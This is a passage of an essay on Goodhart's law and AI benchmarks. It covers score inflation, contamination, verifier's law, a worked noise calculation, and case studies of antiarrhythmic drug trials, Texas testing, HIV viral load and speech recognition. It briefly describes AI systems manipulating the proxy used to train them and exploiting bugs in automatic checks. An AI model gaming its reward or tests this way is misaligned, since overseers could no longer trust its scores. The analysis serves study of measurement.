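# Goodhart's law and AI benchmarks: why fields without a robust measure of success may seem to progress slowly

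## Goodhart's law, AI benchmarks and the argument about hard-to-measure fields

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about monetary policy, and others have since applied it to schools, hospitals and universities. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between designs, report them when announcing new models, and sometimes tune their systems for particular benchmarks, so the scores are under the kind of pressure Goodhart described.

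A further argument based on Goodhart's law is that fields with only weak proxies for success advance more slowly, or appear to. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people want but cannot measure directly, as an exam mark stands in for an education. Some fields instead have a robust measure of success, meaning one that still tracks what people want after they have optimised for it. Short-range weather forecasting comes close, because the next day's weather shows who was right and no forecaster can influence it.

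A field's actual progress can differ from its apparent progress, so evidence that one is slow may not show that the other is. True capability is what a system can do on the work people care about, as opposed to its score. Apparent progress is how fast a field seems to be moving to people who watch its scores or use its products. A weak measure can slow gains in true capability while scores rise quickly, and it can also make a field that is progressing well appear stalled.

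### How a benchmark produces a score

Researchers traditionally hold back part of their data as a test set and reuse it so that results from different groups stay comparable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how a research community agrees on a dataset and on a metric that reduces performance to a single score, then ranks systems on a leaderboard, which encourages competition.

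*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon that the designers want to know about, a task that should call on it, and a metric that scores the task. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is exact match. The model writes out an answer to each problem, and a program picks out the final number and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of problems where the two match. The program is an automatic check, meaning that it decides whether an answer is right without human judgment.

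A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the test is set up. GSM8K's designers saw that arithmetic mistakes could hide sound reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues prefer to build the arithmetic into the scoring, because otherwise two laboratories can report different scores for equally good models. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, so a model that could otherwise answer correctly can fail because of the format.

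Concluding that a model is "good at reasoning" because it scored 83 percent on these problems requires a further inference. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people treat the results as evidence of logical reasoning in general. They also think that contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has probably raised GSM8K scores over time, because models did significantly worse when other researchers gave them a new set of similar questions.

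That second measurement is a re-test, which uses items or judges that played no part in development. Re-tests can expose score inflation, where scores rise more than true capability does. Without a re-test, an outsider who sees a score go up has little way to tell how much of the rise reflects true capability.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart originally wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He was referring to relations that economists find in data. For example, a central bank may notice that some measure of the money supply moves with inflation and try to control inflation by controlling that measure. Banks and borrowers then change their behavior, and the two stop moving together.

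The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea about social statistics. He thought that the more weight people give a quantitative indicator in social decisions, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably has precedence, and versions of his law date back to 1969. Campbell also went further than Goodhart, who described a statistical relation that breaks. He thought that the damage spreads from the indicator to the work itself, which matters for the argument about slow fields.

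Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had published a close variant in 1996. This wording leaves out how hard people can optimize for a measure before it fails, and what goes wrong when it does.

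*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three problems with benchmarks: training on public data that includes the test items, selective reporting of results, and tuning a system to the preferences of its raters. Each weakens the correlation between score and ability. The paper adds that even when developers are honest, a high score on a static benchmark cannot show how a model will do when conditions change, because the benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed range of cases. However, this limit applies to every exam, and the argument does not establish how much performance would drop in any given case.

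### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" only for cases in which optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects for lucky noise as well as real quality. A laboratory that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is therefore selecting partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, treats it as the easiest variant to beat: "just use Bayes!" This means discounting a high score according to how noisy the measure is. The two views are compatible,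 because discounting gives a fair estimate of how good the winner is but does not recover a better candidate that bad luck pushed down the ranking.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A chatbot tuned very hard to maximise predicted human ratings may write answers unlike any that humans have rated. In an early computing example, George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan a diet, and the first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply once a system moves beyond the typical range.

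In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy, or on something correlated with it, and the action does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with reward models, which predict how highly people will rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be good and long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Developers who then select for high predicted ratings get longer answers that are no better.

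Adversarial Goodhart involves other parties with goals of their own. If customers choose models from a leaderboard, a developer has a reason to train on the leaderboard's questions. The system being trained can also be the adversary if it manipulates the proxy used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models in its experiments, which were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its findings might not hold once models became capable of them. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to this variant because the people being measured corrupt the measure.

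### How good the benchmarks are to begin with

All four mechanisms start with a proxy that tracks its goal reasonably well. Bean and colleagues have made the broadest survey of whether AI benchmarks track their goals that well. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

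Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure. But 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested because they concerned notions, such as harmlessness, on which researchers disagree. That leaves about 41 percent of all the papers with a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half (53.4 percent) presented evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models, so readers of the rest had no formal way to tell whether one model scored higher than another by chance.

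The choice of tasks also raised problems. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 42.6 percent reused at least some items from existing benchmarks, and 12.3 percent relied entirely on readily available datasets. Tasks chosen for convenience can give misleading results. For example, the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score poorly predicts how it will handle large numbers.

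These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its designers never defended it in print. Coding the papers also took a good deal of judgment. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

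In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used benchmark results to assess validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should produce similar rankings, and each should agree more with the other than with a reasoning benchmark.

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed in their rankings as closely as those for the same concept, so tests of "reasoning" and "knowledge" may measure much the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. Commercial developers often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark, so a model that has only become better at reasoning may appear less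 biased.

Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation between two benchmarks can mean that one of them is invalid, or that their designers had different but equally reasonable ideas of the concept. Either way, someone who wants to know whether models have become safer gets a different answer depending on the benchmark. This is the situation where the argument about slow fields ought to apply.

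### Five routes from a weak measure to a slow field

A poor benchmark is a nuisance, but it does not by itself mean that the field is moving slowly. The benchmark would have to affect the pace of the work through some mechanism, and at least five are plausible.

Selection error is choosing the worse method because the measure is too noisy to show which is better. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for benchmark designers drafted in 2022 by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, advises making a test large enough to detect a 1 percent improvement reliably, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples. Suppose that one model's true accuracy is 80 percent and another's is 81. On separate tests of 200 questions each, chance typically moves a score by nearly 3 points either way, and the worse model comes out ahead roughly four times in ten. With 5,000 questions each,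 that happens about one time in ten. Machine learning advances largely through many small improvements, so researchers who cannot detect them will often keep the worse method.

A weak measure can also leave developers without a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat what earned it a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the reward when an automatic check accepts the model's answer. Where no such check exists, developers have to pay people for judgments, which are slower, costlier and noisier. Jason Wei (2025) generalizes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, claiming that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily one can verify a solution, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls this verifier's law.

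Wei gives five conditions for a task of this kind. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely follows the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. A sudoku meets most of these easily, whereas a claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli would take years to check. Whether a task meets the conditions can change, since an answer key or a good set of test cases can make it much easier to verify. In the best case the score is the goal itself, as in Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, a problem of the type that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on. A smaller valid hexagon is a better answer, so there is no gap between proxy and goal for optimisation to widen.

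Wei supports the law by remarking that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Wei also observes, benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. Nearly all the well-known ones were therefore easy to verify from the start, and AI's success on them shows little about the tasks that nobody managed to turn into benchmarks. Wei's argument about training is more persuasive. A network learns most when it can take many steps with a lot of information in each, and a fast, accurate check makes that possible.

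Even with a clear signal, researchers can put their effort into raising the score instead of into the underlying work. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that people can build methods that exploit a benchmark's peculiarities without helping to solve the wider problem, and that peer reviewers do not always notice. This can happen without anyone cheating. When a community tries for years to improve on one widely used benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it, and Bean and colleagues describe the result as contamination in effect. As Campbell argued, work on the indicator takes time away from the thing it was supposed to indicate.

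Hidden progress is a real gain in capability that the measure in use does not show. It is common near the top of a scale. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems, so a better model looks the same as its predecessor. All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress at the bottom of a scale, where a system may get better at every part of a long task before it completes a whole one. At first, progress only appears to slow, but it really does slow if researchers mistake flat scores for a lack of progress and drop a method that was working.

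Finally, a field can lose its funders' trust. Funders can rarely judge research directly, so they rely on reported results. After a few breakthroughs that didn't hold up, they may discount the next one whether or not it is genuine, and put their money elsewhere. Funders distrusted speech recognition in this way before the field adopted the common task method, in which rival groups ran their systems on one shared test. Hendrycks and Woodside make a related point about researchers, who favor benchmarks that give a single number outsiders can understand at a glance and avoid those that are awkward to use.

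The idea that measurability would shape AI progress predates Wei's law. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". Easily measured goals have always been easier to pursue, but he expected the gap to be much wider for machine learning than for people and institutions. He warned that systems would optimise measurable goals well past the point where those goals matched what anyone wants, while progress on other goals lagged and people gradually lost the ability to steer.

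One reply is that people notice when a proxy fails. Dantzig rejected a computed diet that included 500 gallons of vinegar, and after several more attempts settled for a common-sense one. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo harms such as feeds that manipulate users to maximise clicks. The reply works best when the failure is obvious. A benchmark score that is a few points too high looks the same as a correct one, so finding the error takes a separate measurement.

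A more troublesome objection is that hard-to-measure fields also tend to have less data and slower experiments. Economists have at most a few hundred readings of a country's GDP, far too few for deep learning however precise they are. Wei attributes the digital world's lead over the physical one to faster iteration. Comparing easily measured fields with the rest therefore mixes the effects of measurement, data and iteration speed. Studying a single field before and after its measure changed would be more informative.

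### Two fields with different measures

A small calculation can isolate the effect of noise. Suppose researchers in two fields each try 20 methods and keep the one with the best score. The true quality of the methods has a standard deviation of 1 in both fields. The measurement error, e, has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the precise field and 3 in the noisy one. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed. This is a pure case of regressional Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same model in general terms.

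A score is the sum of quality and error, so scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + e²). The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.867 standard deviations above the mean. The expected score of the winning method is therefore

1.867 × √(1 + e²).

Only part of that is quality. Quality accounts for a share 1/(1 + e²) of the variance in scores, and under these assumptions the same share of any high score is real on average. Multiplying the winning score by this share gives the winner's expected true quality:

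1.867 / √(1 + e²).

| | Precise field (e = 0.5) | Noisy field (e = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and quality | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Gain in score | 2.09 | 5.90 |
| Gain in true quality | 1.67 | 0.59 |
| Real share of the gain in score | 80% | 10% |

With a perfect measure, researchers in either field would have gained 1.867. Researchers in the precise field gain most of that, while those in the noisy field gain less than a third, even though both groups had equally good methods to choose from. About 27 percent of the time, the method that scores highest in the noisy field is worse than average. Selection error therefore slows true progress, and in this example the precise field gains 2.8 times as much as the noisy one.

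The scores differ by the same factor in the opposite direction, so an observer who sees only the scores will conclude that the noisy field is progressing almost three times as fast. Re-testing the two winners would correct this impression. New errors average zero, so a winner's expected score on a re-test is its true quality. The precise field's expected score drops from 2.09 to 1.67, and the noisy field's drops from 5.90 to 0.59.

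If more careful observers divided each gain by the spread of scores in its field, they would get 1.867 for both and conclude that the two fields had progressed equally. If they knew the size of the error and discounted for it, as *Embedded Agency* recommends, they would get 1.67 and 0.59 without a re-test. But this requires an estimate of the error, and only 16.0 percent of the benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

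The noisy field could also improve its measure by averaging 36 independent measurements of each method, which would cut the error from 3 to 0.5. Averaging reduces only noise, meaning errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If a test consistently rewards long answers, repeating it won't remove that bias.

The example is mild because it assumes a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further becomes useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. With normal errors they find only a very weak effect, in which the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero extremely slowly. Within the top 5 percent of scores, the correlation falls from 0.89 to about 0.60 in the precise field and from 0.32 to about 0.12 in the noisy one.

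Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not negligible. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative among top scorers, so that pushing the measure higher makes the outcome worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for such cases. With an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Benchmark errors may well have tails like this, since a single bug in an automatic check can give full marks to a system that has learned only to exploit the bug, and a search for the highest score is likely to find such bugs.

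The calculation counts against the simple version of the argument about slow fields. If noise in the measure were the only factor, the fields with the weakest measures would show the largest reported gains, at least until a re-test. Effort spent on the score also inflates reported gains, since it raises scores more than true capability. Neither noise nor this effort can explain why a field would look slow to people who take its scores at face value.

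Slow apparent progress must have other causes. Without a training signal, the search for better systems barely starts, so capability and scores both stay low. Progress can also be hidden, with capability rising while scores stay flat. Noise helps hide it when people insist on seeing each improvement in a direct comparison. A method that is better than its rival by half a standard deviation gets the higher score 76 percent of the time in the precise field but only 55 percent of the time in the noisy one, so a cautious researcher in the noisy field would often report no difference. Progress can also appear slow later, after re-tests have deflated so many results that funders stop believing new ones. Finally, some fields look slow because their problems are hard, and a better measure would only confirm that progress is slow.

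## Heart drugs and school tests: when the target improved and the outcome did not

A measure can mislead even when it has little noise. In the 1980s, doctors treating heart attack patients could measure their proxy quite accurately, but some of the drugs that improved it turned out to kill people. Schools in Texas and elsewhere had a milder version of the problem. In both cases, researchers later measured the outcome people cared about, or something closer to it, separately from the target.

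### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

The endpoint of a drug trial is the result researchers use to judge the drug. Patients mostly want to live longer or feel better, but a trial may need thousands of people and several years to detect a difference in survival. So researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or similar measurement that stands in for the outcome. For example, lower blood pressure can stand in for fewer strokes.

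After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, described these beats as a risk factor for death and said that doctors often treated them with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that in an extra beat the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood, and that such beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. It was therefore plausible that a drug that stopped the extra beats would prevent some of these deaths. Doctors could soon check whether a drug had stopped them by using a Holter monitor, a portable recorder that the patient wears.

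*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide, one of the drugs, to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began two years later to test whether suppressing extra beats saved lives.

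### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. They first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 30, 1989, they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 percent, and had randomly assigned these patients to receive the drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients whose proxy a drug could improve. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in this group.

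In 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final counts, which cover an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

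About 8.3 percent of the patients on the drugs died, against 3.5 percent of those on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as angina and fainting were equally common in both groups, and Echt and colleagues could not explain how the drugs raised the death rate. The trial continued with moricizine alone, but the investigators ended that part early too, after more of the patients taking it died or had cardiac arrests.

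This is an example of causal Goodhart. Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not lower the risk of death. The extra beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, or they may do some harm while the drugs do more. The trial does not show which explanation is correct.

More careful statistics would probably not have exposed the problem beforehand. Earlier studies had adjusted for how weakly the heart pumped and found that arrhythmia still predicted cardiac death. But even after such an adjustment, a correlation does not show what will happen when someone changes the predictor.

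The death rates also show why a surrogate was attractive. If a drug prevented a quarter of the deaths in the placebo group, a trial of the same duration would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. The harm from encainide and flecainide was detectable among 1,500 patients only because it was so large.

Most people accept the result but disagree about what it means. Philosophers of science usually treat the case as a warning against trusting a plausible mechanism over trial statistics. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a rival account by the philosopher Holman, who puts more weight on the drug industry's financial interests. If Holman is right, the case is also partly adversarial, because companies that sold the drugs had a stake in the proxy. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review,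 accepts the finding for patients who have had a heart attack but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not enrolled.

### Texas test scores

In the 1990s Texas tested its students every year in reading and mathematics. Students had to pass to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Between 1994 and 2000 the pass rate on the tenth-grade exam rose from 57 to 78 percent, and people began to talk about a "Texas miracle."

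In the RAND Corporation paper *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with Texas results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in each state and has no consequences for their schools. They divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to put the two tests on one scale.

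Texas students improved in the 1990s, but by less than their scores on the state test suggested. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students in Texas and by 0.15 for students of color. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 across groups, roughly two to three times as much. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's NAEP gains were larger, at 0.25 to 0.43, and clearly exceeded the national ones, but its gains on the state test were larger still.

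The two tests even showed the gap between racial groups moving in opposite directions. On the NAEP reading test in 1998, the average white fourth-grader in Texas scored one standard deviation above the average black fourth-grader, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk substantially.

Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible cause, though they did not study it directly. Texas published its questions after each exam, and the next year's exam was very similar, so schools could drill students in particular types of question. Some students were also already close to the maximum score on the state test, and if the strongest students cannot score any higher, weaker ones will appear to catch up.

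*RAND versus RAND*, a critical review in Education Next, pointed out that scores should rise faster on a test that matches a state's curriculum than on a general one. It also attacked a side study of 20 Texas schools, where average scores on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with average scores on another mathematics test, although the three tests that RAND gave correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. Klein and colleagues had themselves warned that the 20 schools were not representative. The review also reported that state scores fell as poverty rose across all Texas schools, as is usual, but not in the 20. The side study therefore deserves little weight.

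The review also noted a conflict with other RAND research. Education Week (2000) reported that David Grissmer had found that Texas and North Carolina made the largest average NAEP gains of any states between 1990 and 1996. Grissmer used different years and more tests. But Texas could outpace other states on NAEP and still have state scores that overstated its progress, so Grissmer's finding does not explain the difference between the two tests, though the point about the curriculum might.

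### Giving a district its old test again

An earlier experiment comes closer to separating real learning from familiarity with a test. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the average for the spring of third grade and 0.1 is one month of schooling.

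In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in third-grade mathematics on the old test. A new test replaced it in 1987, and the median dropped to 3.7, then climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers also gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools. The median was 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 level. The published figures did not show this decline, because they included only new-test scores after 1986.

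To check whether students had just not tried on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave another group a second version of the district's current test, also without consequences. Their scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month. A third group took a test that covered the same content with different types of question. The researchers had calibrated this test in other districts to allow for its difficulty. In mathematics, these students scored seven months lower than on the official test.

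The results for reading were less clear. Scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months, but scores on the new test had hardly recovered since 1987. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on both. Score inflation evidently varies between subjects, even in the same schools.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which attacks this line of research, calls the evidence thin because much of it comes from one unnamed district and unnamed tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts saw participation as politically risky, and one of their main sites withdrew over that risk weeks before testing. Even so, outsiders cannot check the data. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) offers some support from a survey of Kentucky teachers about another high-stakes test. The teachers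 attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge.

In a much larger comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores with NAEP changes for the same state, grade and subject between 2009 and 2024. On average, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. The fourth-grade reading figures for Texas in the 1990s imply a larger gap, about 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations every two years. The paper says the average gap fits both score inflation and a closer match between state tests and what schools teach.

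*Two Watches* also shows that an unbiased re-test can be very noisy. NAEP samples relatively few students per state, and at most half of the variation in its two-year changes reflects real differences between states. State tests are biased upwards but much more precise, because they cover nearly every student. After correcting the state results for bias and discounting them heavily, reardon and colleagues could estimate the true NAEP change since 2015 with a typical error of 0.025 standard deviations, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own figures. They needed NAEP results to work out the correction.

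NAEP is itself only a proxy for what people want from schools. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed Texas students of the 1990s into adulthood. The state raised its required pass rates over time, so a school could be in danger of a bad rating one year and safe in another, and the researchers compared year groups within the same school. They gave their main figures in Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*

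In schools at risk of the lowest rating, students who had failed an eighth-grade exam did better in tenth-grade mathematics. They were also 1.3 percentage points more likely to get a bachelor's degree, and at age 25 they earned about $300 a year more. In schools close to the second-highest rating, similar students were 0.7 percentage points less likely to get a degree and earned $748 a year less at 25.

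The schools at risk were mostly large and had many failing students, so they had to teach more mathematics to enough of those students to meet their target. The higher-scoring schools were smaller and could reach their target by moving a few weak students into special education, where their scores did not count towards the rating. The pressure more than doubled a weak student's chance of being moved. So whether a target did good or harm depended on the easiest way for a school to meet it.

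### HIV viral load, a surrogate that held up

Viral load is the concentration of HIV's genetic material, RNA, in a patient's blood plasma. In the 1990s, most HIV drugs first reached the market through accelerated approval. This process lets the FDA approve a drug based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, if the company keeps studying the drug. For full approval, companies had to run trials that measured deaths or disease progression.

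The FDA's *Human Immunodeficiency Virus-1 Infection* (2015), a guide for drug developers, recounts how viral load came to replace those outcomes. In 1996 and 1997, scientists from industry, universities and government analysed several trials with more than 5,000 patients in total. Doctors had known that people with extra heartbeats died more often, but the HIV scientists examined how patients fared after a drug had changed the proxy, which was more informative. Patients whose viral load fell further after treatment were less likely to become ill or die. This held across different starting viral loads, immune cell counts, earlier treatments and drug regimens.

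Murray, Elashoff and colleagues (1999), in *The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, found a lower risk of AIDS or death even when plasma HIV RNA fell by only about two-thirds (0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). That is about the smallest change the laboratory test could distinguish from its own variation. Larger and longer-lasting falls were associated with lower risks.

An FDA advisory committee accepted the half-log threshold in July 1997, though the trade publication Pink Sheet recorded reservations. Fred Valentine of New York University was convinced of the correlation but remained "hung up on a laboratory change equaling clinical benefit." His doubt was reasonable, because patients whose virus falls furthest may also have been healthier to begin with or take their pills most reliably.

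Later evidence addressed much of this concern. Across 12 trials, a half-log difference in viral load between treatment groups was associated with less disease progression. Random assignment spreads healthier and more diligent patients across the groups, so differences between patients are less likely to explain this result. In another trial, patients who suppressed the virus continuously did better than those who took breaks from treatment.

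The FDA also notes that 13 drugs entered the market after 1997 based on 24 weeks of viral load data, and that none later lost the efficacy it had shown at approval. But that later efficacy was also measured by viral load, at 48 weeks and beyond, so this shows only that early viral load results predicted later ones. The evidence that viral load predicts survival comes from the outcome trials and from the fall in AIDS deaths once combination therapy spread.

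Viral load can miss toxic effects and resistance to several drugs at once, which uses up a patient's future treatment options (Gilbert, DeGruttola and colleagues, 2001, *Virologic and regimen termination surrogate end points in AIDS clinical trials*). The FDA's committee had also wanted changes in immune cell counts to be consistent with changes in viral load, so the agency did not depend on a single number.

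With the surrogate, companies could seek accelerated approval after 24 weeks and full approval after 48. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) recommended at least two trials of 24 weeks or more for accelerated approval. The exact time saved is hard to estimate because trials that counted deaths were becoming less practical as treatment improved.

In 1999 a monitoring board recommended halting a 2,500-patient trial of Remune, an experimental HIV treatment, after finding no significant difference in clinical outcomes. Remune may not have worked, but BioCentury's *Hoping to join the cocktail party* (1999) reported that combination therapy had made it difficult for any new treatment to show an effect on AIDS illnesses or deaths. The outcome was approaching saturation, because when patients rarely fall ill on existing drugs, a better drug has little room to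 show its advantage.

### Measurement and the speed of a field

Alzheimer's researchers have no comparable surrogate. Their leading candidate is amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. According to headlines on Pink Sheet's *A Milestone for Accelerated Approval*, the FDA was in no hurry to call amyloid a validated surrogate after approving Leqembi, a drug that clears these plaques, and said it would judge each use individually. Developers who want to show a benefit therefore have to track memory and everyday functioning, which decline slowly. Without counting time for recruitment and analysis, a decade has room for 21 successive 24-week trials but only six 18-month trials, so researchers running the longer trials get far fewer chances to learn from a failure and try again.

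This doesn't mean drug developers should use whatever surrogate is available, though many already do. RAPS (2019), a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a review of FDA guidance for 27 uses of drugs. The agency recommended surrogates for 21 of them, alone or combined with other outcomes. The reviewers thought none of these recommendations met the conditions for justifying a surrogate, though they accepted HIV viral load as valid. Heart rhythm research also moved quickly by its own measure, finding drugs that suppressed extra beats in three-quarters of patients, and it would have looked successful for longer if nobody had counted deaths.

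The contrast between HIV and Alzheimer's is also weak evidence that measurement determines how fast a field progresses, because the diseases differ in difficulty. Scientists had identified HIV and could attack it directly, but they still disagree about how far amyloid causes Alzheimer's. In addition, combination therapy had already begun to reduce deaths before the committee met in 1997, so the decision to accept viral load for full approval cannot explain that breakthrough. Surrogates may still have helped by bringing the earlier drugs to market sooner.

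Progress can also produce a good measure. Scientists needed drugs that substantially lowered the virus, and trials that had counted deaths, to learn that lowering it prevents deaths. Researchers studying a disease that has no very effective treatment cannot easily validate a surrogate, however well they understand the problem. So diseases with trusted surrogates would tend to be those where treatment had advanced, even if the surrogates had not sped up that progress.

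## Speech recognition before and after a shared test

Speech recognition allows a better comparison than HIV and Alzheimer's do, because the same field worked first without a shared test and then with one. Before the mid-1980s, American laboratories mostly chose their own tasks and reported their own results. After that, their main government funder had them test their systems on the same recordings and compare error rates. Speech recognition improved greatly, but computers, data and methods also changed in those years.

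### John Pierce's case against speech research

In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the committee. After its report, American funding agencies largely stopped funding machine translation, as Church and Liberman recount in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021).

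Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He argued that people guess much of what they hear from context, so a machine that could transcribe anyone on any subject would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language. Existing systems got about 95 percent of words right with small vocabularies and a few speakers, and he saw no economic use for that. He thought glamour sustained the field, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

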